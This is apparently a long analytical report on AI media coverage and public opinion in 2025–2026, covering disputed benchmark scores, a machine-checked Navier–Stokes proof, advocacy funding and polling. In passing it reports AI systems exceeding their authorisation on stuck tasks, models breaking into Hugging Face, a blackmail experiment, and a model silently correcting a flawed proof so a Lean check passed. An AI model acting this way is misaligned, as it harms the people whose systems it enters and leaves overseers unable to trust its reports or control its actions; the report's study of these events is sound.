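The comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two scores came from different harnesses, and only Sol's came from the standard one. The Next Web pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own launch story had made the same comparison without warning. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

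OpenAI had a reasonable case for the adapter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI argued that the standard harness understated what Sol could do. Human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, and any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can turn on the same features. But the argument also applies to Sol. If its score also tripled on the puzzles behind the 7.8%, the matching comparison would be 99.9% against about 23%.

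The lower figure was openly reported. Buntz (2026) put both results in a launch-day headline, with the standard one first: *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Willison led with 99.9% on his blog but gave 62.7% in the same sentence. Lack of time explains some bad reporting of system cards, but it explains less here because the qualification was a single number in the same table.

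OpenAI was less consistent. According to The Next Web, the draft it sent to reporters under embargo gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter result at the highest reasoning setting, while the published post gave 99.99%, slightly more than ARC Prize's own figure. Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that OpenAI had changed five other published scores after the launch, some more than once. A researcher at another AI company told Fortune that such figures often change in the last hours before a release. Even if so, an article written from the first version will still have the old figures.

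OpenAI presented the result as evidence that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, had arrived. In its launch post, it quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the foundation had tested. The foundation was just as enthusiastic in its post but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

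The same launch post contained a safety result that deserves as much care. The Hugging Face breach had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model stuck on a hard or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Readers need to know how many attempts there were, because if a model had no violations in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be about 3%, which would matter a good deal to a company running thousands of agents.

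### What OpenAI proved about fluids

On 8 September, a few hours before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offered $1 million each in 2000.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Cook complained in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that some reports speak of "solving" the equations, which engineers have done approximately on computers for decades. The Clay prize is for settling a theoretical question, which is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay's official statement allows four answers. A and B are proofs that the flow always stays smooth, and C and D are proofs that it can break down, possibly with an outside force pushing the fluid.

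OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to prove that smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid (statements C and D of the official problem). In its proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours. The proof didn't settle whether solutions can break down without an outside force.

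Headlines varied in how firmly they presented OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) stated it as fact, though the article's text added "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* attributed the claim to OpenAI and mentioned experts' scepticism, but led with the money and the time. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, expressed more doubt. That article's timestamp is nearly three hours later than an OpenAI thread on X that linked to a PDF, so the warning may already have been out of date.

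Some corrections then went too far. Josh of Arc's *What the Hell Happened This Week?* (2026) described early rumours of a complete solution and concluded that the problem "had not been fully solved" because the result covered only limited conditions. But Clay's problem statement requires only one of the four answers, and it explicitly allows a force in C and D.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's lack of intent to claim the Millennium Prize as a sign of how the company rated its own work. That inference is weak because, under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, nobody can win until a solution has been in print in a qualifying publication for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI therefore could not win before late 2028. The article also confused two results on the Euler equations, which describe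 fluids without viscosity. It credited Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with solving the version without a force, but OpenAI's agents had produced that result, and the two mathematicians had solved the version with a force.

### Has anyone checked the proof?

OpenAI published a 166-page paper with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that the code had passed this check. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that because of this, there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. He also said the paper "is not written for humans" and hadn't taught mathematicians much so far.

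The proof checker Lean checks only what somebody types into it, which may differ from the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a deliberately wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to put that proof into Lean. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model used the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned code that passed. Someone who saw only the successful check might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

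Bastounis and colleagues then found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. At one step, the paper limits the size of a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another quantity, but the nearest Lean result needs five, so it is a weaker statement. At another step, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accepted that the code supports the theorem and did not claim that the written proof was wrong, but they argued that the paper still needs the same review as any other.

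Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a computer check did not match an AI's proof, but explained that the mismatch was "unlikely to be fatal" and that OpenAI thought its models might have found two different proofs. Without that explanation, a headline such as "Computer check doesn't match AI's proof" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean that the proof had failed.

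By late November 2026, there was strong machine-checked evidence for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, but much less human confirmation of the paper. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) had said that the problem "may finally have been resolved". According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute had said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying a BBC report, noted that people had not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, that Alpöge had announced that month.

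Buckmaster and Alpöge also claimed in November to have produced a breakdown with no outside force, but they had not yet released a file of numerical data that others need to check the claim. The Hindustan Times explainer says near the top that nobody outside the team had checked "the Navier-Stokes claim". It apparently means this newer claim, but a hurried reader could easily think it means OpenAI's.

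### Why the figure spreads and the correction doesn't

A reporter can copy a number correctly without understanding it. Figures like "95%" and "99.9%" stay the same each time a story is rewritten, while the explanation of what counted as a pilot or what the model remembered between moves gets shorter and eventually disappears. Numbers also make very different studies look equally exact. ARC Prize's score came from repeatable tests, while NANDA's figure came largely from conversations.

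Reporters check a claim less when it comes from a well-known institution. "MIT report" in a headline suggests the university's backing, although the work came from one project there with a small sample of 52 interviews. Apple's name had a similar effect, as did the quote from Kamradt in OpenAI's launch post. Reporters have to trust someone on technical subjects, and these are sensible sources to start with, but a source's reputation doesn't show whether its sample is representative.

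A clear verdict is useful in an argument. Someone who already thinks AI is a bubble can post the 95% figure without comment, and someone who expects AGI soon can do the same with 99.9%. Neither gains much from a qualified finding such as "results depended on the harness". The same incentives can therefore push public understanding of AI in either direction, depending on what was published that week. Trends are also less newsworthy because they don't happen on a particular day.

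Corrections, like failed replications, arrive late and are usually more technical than the original claim. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The study did not compare claims with their corrections, so it only suggests how corrections might spread.

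Even a widely read correction misses most of the people who saw the original claim. Suppose that, out of 10 million people who follow the news, 2 million see a claim and 1 million see the correction. If the two audiences are unrelated, only 200,000 people see both. Nine in ten of those who saw the claim never learn that it was wrong, and 800,000 of the correction's readers never saw the claim. Real audiences overlap more, since people interested in AI read more about it, but casual readers are most likely to see one headline and read nothing further. The Next Web published its admission about Astra as a separate article, so someone who had read the launch story would have had to find it separately.

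### The headlines and the trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a steadier picture of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, combines each model's results from many tests into one score, giving more credit for success on harder tests. The scores have no natural unit, but they can be used to compare models that were evaluated on different tests.

| Date | Best model | Index score | News about AI at the time |
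|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 142.3 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 95% of organisations get no return |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and a Navier–Stokes proof |

From o1 to Astra, the best score rose by 24.7 points in 21 months, or about 14 points a year. A straight line between them passes through 151.7 in August 2025, the month of the 95% headlines. GPT-5 was less than two points below that line, or about six weeks behind. Epoch had separately estimated a trend of 14 points a year from data up to 1 September 2026, just before Astra's release. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 165 for that month, and Astra scored 167. Newspaper readers could have concluded that AI stalled one year and advanced suddenly the next, but the pace on this measure barely changed.

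The index can't show that any of the four stories was false. It is based on tests, so it doesn't measure whether companies were making money, and a model can improve on every test in it and still fail to solve a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It also covers few unreleased models. OpenAI described the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than Astra, so the best published score in September 2026 was probably already out of date. An editor could have put that month's news in proportion by printing the index beside it, with a note that the companies had more capable models in their laboratories.

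## How safety advocates try to reach the public directly

People who dislike how reporters cover AI safety research can reach the public directly by publishing books, podcasts and videos, or by paying someone who already has an audience. AI safety groups started doing this late. For about a decade, their donors mostly funded efforts to persuade universities, companies and governments, and some of their allies thought publicity could do lasting harm.

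### The case for restraint

Vaughan (2017) set out this worry in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the effective altruism movement. Fidelity here means how much of an idea's detail survives when somebody passes it on. Vaughan was writing about the movement's ideas in general, but the movement's donors also paid for much of the early work on AI risk.

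The main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The philosopher William MacAskill had defended it in a 15-page paper, and the full argument depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job. After he and others promoted a simple version in the mass media, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it has room for, how much nuance it allows, whether people in that setting are likely to change their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust to listeners' responses. A long private conversation does well on all four criteria, which a political argument on Twitter fails. So the Centre moved away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences and academic work.

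Vaughan also relied on an argument from *How valuable is movement growth* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), which distinguishes between how many people have heard of a movement and how well disposed they are towards it. Suppose that 1,000 people would support a movement if somebody explained it carefully. A crude article reaches 600 of them, wins over 60 and permanently puts off 200. The movement gains 60 supporters, but it can now never win over more than 800 of the 1,000.

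The numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the word "permanently". Vaughan gave examples of distortion but no evidence that people who first hear a crude version of an idea are hard to persuade later. Restraint also works only while advocates control whether the public hears about the subject. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI was widely discussed, and advocates who kept quiet left others to explain it.

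### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a statement of a single 22-word sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

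The statement was a single sentence with almost no room for nuance, so by Vaughan's standards it was a poor way to communicate. But it was hard to distort, because any newspaper could print it in full. It left out how likely the signatories thought extinction was, why they thought so and what anyone should do. These omissions probably helped attract signatures from AI executives who had not signed the letter.

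Both documents received enormous coverage, but how the public responded is less clear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now campaign on AI safety.

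Searches are a weak measure of concern, since someone who has just read a 22-word warning has little reason to look up "AI extinction". The letters were also partly meant for governments, and may have persuaded officials such as Ursula von der Leyen without changing public opinion much.

### Books, films and long videos

Advocates turned to longer formats in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI might escape human control, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A documentary, *The AI Doc*, followed in 2026. Its trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by that spring, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

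Jeffrey Ladish, who appears in the trailer, left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems can evade human control. He told an audience of video makers in Berkeley that the field now had plenty of research on the subject and needed people to explain it. He also warned them against using the field's vocabulary, saying, "No one will understand you."

A 27-minute film or a two-hour interview can include the test conditions that a headline leaves out, but most viewers don't watch all of it. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos and podcasts about AI safety, reported that people watched an average of about 40% of one of his better 12-minute videos but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. At that rate, the average viewer of a two-hour interview sees about 14 minutes. That is far longer than a television news item, but a caveat in the second hour will reach very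 few people.

### Paying creators

In a typical sponsorship, an advocacy group pays a popular creator to make a video about AI risk or to cover the subject in a regular programme. The group thereby reaches an audience that already trusts the creator. It may also give viewers a link, for example to a form for writing to a politician.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, reaches far more people through videos it pays for than through its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on the channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 received 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

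Other funders pay for a creator's time. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video and social media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their posts in that time were about AI's effects on society, which could include videos about jobs as well as catastrophe.

Creators who accept sponsorship don't necessarily agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views. But a fellowship is harder to disclose than a single advertisement, because nobody paid for any particular post and so a fellow's posts may carry no label. Viewers should still know that the creator had agreed to cover the subject.

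Creators who bypass editors still face the platform's incentives. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that did poorly at first. Based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The detail was probably a scenario in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave a fictional executive to die. Anthropic had stressed that this scenario was extremely contrived.

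Spartz believed the title made the difference, though one before-and-after comparison can't show that it did. He later moved from news about AI to stories about how it might take over the world. Vaughan had counted audience feedback as an advantage because it helps a speaker correct misunderstandings. YouTube gives creators plenty of feedback, but mostly about what people click on and how long they watch. A creator who follows it closely can end up with a more misleading title than he started with.

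### Counting viewing minutes

Donors wanted to know which videos were worth paying for. In September 2025, Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, proposed a measure called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

Quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the result by the cost of the videos, including the makers' unpaid time, gives a figure per dollar. The first three terms give the total minutes people spent watching. The other three are weights that Abramovitch chose himself:

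- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or more relevant skills.
- **Fidelity** is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos.
- **Alignment** runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

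Trazzi disputed the figures for his TikTok clips in the comments on the forum version of *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*. He reported 4.15 million minutes of viewing over about 13 weeks. Abramovitch valued Trazzi's time at $2,000 a week, or $26,000 in all. The table applies each man's weights to the same minutes and cost.

| | Abramovitch's weights | Trazzi's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per dollar | 160 | 160 |
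| Audience | 2 | 3 |
| Fidelity | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Alignment | About 0.5 (implied by his total) | 0.75 |
| Combined weight | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 16 | About 160 |

Abramovitch estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would produce about 24, not counting the cost of making it. Trazzi's clips are therefore about as cost-effective as a good channel under his own weights, but less cost-effective than the Super Bowl advertisement under Abramovitch's.

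The raw data were also unreliable. Abramovitch had first credited Trazzi's clips with only 18 minutes per dollar, because he had to estimate how long people watched them. Miles said the estimate for his work left out the videos he made for another channel, Computerphile, and overstated his funding. He calculated that his cost-effectiveness was at least 12 times what Abramovitch had reported. A commenter who ranked the channels by views per dollar put Trazzi's clips first and Miles near the bottom.

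Abramovitch invited readers to substitute their own weights and said the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. His publisher, Manifund, funds such videos, so it had an interest in the results. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* soon used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a paid programme for 20 creators, which it called "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

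Even with perfect data, the formula would not measure public understanding. Miles's audience got a weight of 12 largely because, when Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people whose AI safety videos they watched, they named Miles first. Abramovitch met about 46 of them at two social venues in San Francisco. That is a reasonable way to find out who inspires future researchers, but it gives ordinary viewers little weight. The formula also has no term for accuracy, so a well-reasoned video arguing that the danger is small would get a negative score from a donor who disagrees.

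The Existential Risk Observatory places articles about AI risk in the press and surveys people to see whether such coverage changes their beliefs. Its founder reported that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing an article or video, and that the change lasted. From this, and mostly from newspapers' circulation figures, the group estimated that it had changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. The founder admitted that the circulation figures were probably too high, since people in a survey read what they are given, while most people who buy a newspaper skip most of its articles.

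Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting the actions viewers take after watching. His best example was *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, by the YouTube channel Siliconversations, which urged people to email their political representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi said that a video ControlAI made with the animation channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails. He thought Siliconversations did better because the whole video was about sending the email. The number of emails doesn't measure whether viewers understood the research.

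### Groups that favour faster development

Groups backed by the AI industry also pay creators. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise unlimited sums. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the PAC was setting up an offshoot, Build American AI, to campaign for federal rather than state regulation. By August 2026 the offshoot had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

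Part of its money went to influencers. According to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of a Wired investigation, lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered creators $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In a sample script, the creator says China might get her children's personal data and take American jobs. OpenAI and Palantir, a data-analysis company, denied funding either organisation.

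An Instagram creator with 1.4 million followers labelled her post as an advertisement without naming the sponsor. She later added that she was proud to work with Build American AI. Viewers could tell from the first label that someone had paid for the post, but not that the money came from a political group with a position on AI regulation.

Other campaigns were less open. Model Republic concluded in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China* (November 2026) that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts contained no disclosure, though one named Build American AI. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked the super PAC to several accounts that posed as ordinary users and mocked its opponents.

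Build American AI also advertised for supporters and described the more than 500,000 people who signed up as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on the advertisements, or a little over a dollar per person. Transformer also criticised an opposing group, Public First Action, for claiming to fight "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic.

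Much of this evidence comes from people with ties to the safety movement. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center, whose donors fund work on AI risk. Model Republic is linked to the Midas Project, a watchdog run by Johnston that campaigns against AI companies. Their spending findings are still useful because others can check them against advertising records, but the claim about the 80 influencers is an inference from patterns in their posts.

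Nobody has published a total for either side's spending on creators. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 elections. That figure includes Anthropic's money and covers much more than social media, so it can't serve as a total for what groups that want faster development spend on creators.

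### Extinction or jobs?

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI might cause human extinction but think campaigners should start with harms people can already picture instead. They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think the resulting pressure for regulation would also help reduce the larger risks.

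An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

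This method is good at ranking messages, but the message in last place may still motivate some people, even though they found the others more compelling. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist, and better writing might have improved the result for extinction. The test didn't measure whether anyone acted, either. In the researchers' own focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely saw this as a reason to act politically, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

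The Siliconversations video is a counterexample, since its title was about AI killing the viewer and thousands of people responded. It isn't a strong one, because the viewers had chosen to watch and the task took 17 seconds. On a smaller scale, Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," and says they usually want to hear more. Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 also showed that a warning of extinction can hold the public's attention for more than a week, though holding people's attention doesn't necessarily mobilise them.

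The psychological argument also has problems. The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing beliefs. A large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results. Trippenbach and colleagues also cited *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a campaign that worked. They said it worked because its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explains why nuclear war felt real to viewers, but not why a film about mass death didn't drive them away.

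The best evidence for leading with concrete harms is that searches for "AI regulation" rose after the reports of suicides. People reacted to a named teenager and a lawsuit in a way they hadn't to the 2023 statement. But a news event differs from a campaign message, and opponents can use concrete harms too. Build American AI's sample script, which was meant to speed up American AI, was about jobs and children, the two themes that did best in the test.

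Leading with jobs also raises another form of Vaughan's worry. A campaign about chatbots and children could be entirely accurate and still leave its supporters misunderstanding what the campaigners most wanted to prevent. Supporters might win strict rules for children's chatbots and be satisfied, even if nothing had been done about systems that could escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about one harm to create demand for broader regulation, but their message test didn't measure whether it does.

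## What audiences come away believing

Pollsters ask people whether they have heard a warning about AI, how much it worries them and, much less often, what they know about the subject. News reports tend to treat these as the same thing, but someone can follow a story closely and not be worried, and a terrified person may know nothing about the research behind it.

Most polls also measure opinion only once. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of long-run trends, says comparable data on attitudes to AI is rare. A question that a pollster has repeated word for word is therefore more useful than several new ones.

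### One question since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first put the question to 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023. The table adds a second result from YouGov (2023), reported by the trade site MarketingProfs, and later results from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

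| When | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | Not stated | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | YouGov |

In April 2026, after three years of open letters, blackmail tests and books warning of catastrophe, Americans were about as worried about AI causing human extinction as they had been in April 2023. A sample of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the readings between 43% and 46% are hard to tell apart, but the dip in late 2024 is too big to be chance.

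YouGov first asked the question soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, so the series can't show what people thought before the subject was in the news. The ten-point fall by late 2024 suggests that this kind of worry can fade when news coverage declines. But by then many people had also used a chatbot, which may have made AI seem less menacing.

The question's wording is a little awkward, because "how concerned" mixes how likely people think extinction is with how they feel about it. Someone might reasonably be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, or not very concerned if they think it is likely but 500 years away, so the 45% doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone. YouGov also found in April 2023 that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

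People worry much more about other effects of AI than about human extinction. In the April 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs. The second-highest figure, 57%, was for a decline of human oversight in decision-making. Many alignment researchers have a similar worry, though respondents may have been thinking of automated decisions such as loan rejections.

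### Liberals and conservatives moved in different directions

The average doesn't show that concern has risen sharply among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. This comparison covers about three years, so it can't show how much of the rise among liberals came in September 2026.

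At least some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans already existed by early 2026. In a YouGov survey from 18 February to 1 March that year, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race.

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows the same change on a milder question, which asks whether people are more concerned, more excited, or equally both about the growing use of AI in daily life.

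| Year | All adults more concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The only large rise in national concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and AI became a major news story. Overall concern has hardly changed since then, but only because a rise among Democrats offset a fall among Republicans. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% after 2023, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

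Pew did the survey in June and published these figures on 16 September 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic. Anyone who saw them that week could easily have taken them for a reaction to the post.

A third set of polls had similar results. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%.

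Media coverage on its own doesn't explain this well. In Allaham and colleagues' content analysis, right-biased outlets mentioned existential dangers slightly more often than left-biased ones in their articles on AI's harms, which should have worried conservatives more. But the analysis only covers articles through 2024, and few came from right-biased outlets. A more likely explanation is that people followed politicians, since President Trump has backed fast AI development and dismissed the extinction warnings, though none of these polls tested that. If so, conservatives and liberals would now have different reasons to believe the same news report about a safety test.

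### Hearing about AI and worrying about it

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, can be used to check whether people who have heard the most about AI are the most pessimistic, as they should be if coverage simply frightened people. Between 16 June and 19 July 2026, the center asked 1,320 US adults how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI and what effect they expected it to have on the country over the next ten years.

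| Group | Had heard at least a moderate amount | Expected a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 89% | 47% |
| Aged 30–49 | 79% | 42% |
| Aged 50–64 | 70% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 69% | 30% |
| Heavy users of AI | 91% | 29% |
| Light users | 76% | 40% |
| Non-users | 53% | 54% |

The age group that had heard the most about AI was the most pessimistic, but when respondents were grouped by how much they used AI, the group that had heard the most was the least pessimistic. Hearing about AI evidently means different things for different people, and heavy users may have learned about it mostly from using a chatbot. The survey also didn't distinguish hearing about safety research from hearing about a new phone or a local data centre.

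Annenberg had interviewed 1,241 of the same people in February and March. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect was 42% then and 39% in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion about AI can move fast, at least on local data centres, but people's general expectations changed little.

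The repeated interviews also show that asking people how much they have heard about AI gives only a rough measure. Answers in the two waves had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people will have heard more by July, but others who told Annenberg in March that they'd heard a lot probably just gave a different answer on a different day.

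Annenberg finished the interviews for its summer survey two days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the survey is a useful record of opinion before the events that dominated the autumn.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the three weeks after Coxon's post. The best evidence of change over that period comes from a question Reuters and Ipsos had been asking since March.

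Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online over four days ending on 20 September, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Of those surveyed, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is very high for a story about technology policy, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. The question didn't mention Coxon, so the result measures only awareness of the companies' appeals.

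The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39%, up from 36% in August. Reuters correctly called this the highest since March, but the rise is small. If the August sample was about as large as this one, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points. Even if the rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the story, their opinion shifted by only about four points on average (3 ÷ 0.69) after nearly two weeks of heavy coverage.

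The question asks about AI's effect on society now, but the September warnings were about the future, so the question may have missed the relevant change in opinion. A person could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about chatbots at work. People did have opinions about the future, with 55% saying that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% saying it would be a bad thing.

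Other polls from those weeks found a lot of worry but are less useful for measuring change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September.

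Britons also became more worried, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article prompted by the same week of warnings. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) had already reported a sudden ten-point rise, after six years of asking, in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. That survey followed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and the headlines it produced. This is the clearest case of worry rising sharply after a burst of news about the risk, although ChatGPT was also spreading quickly in those months.

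The September polls were taken too soon after the news to show whether its effects lasted. The American figures after 2023 give some reason to expect worry to fade, but nothing like the Hugging Face breach had happened in 2023.

### From 27% to 73%

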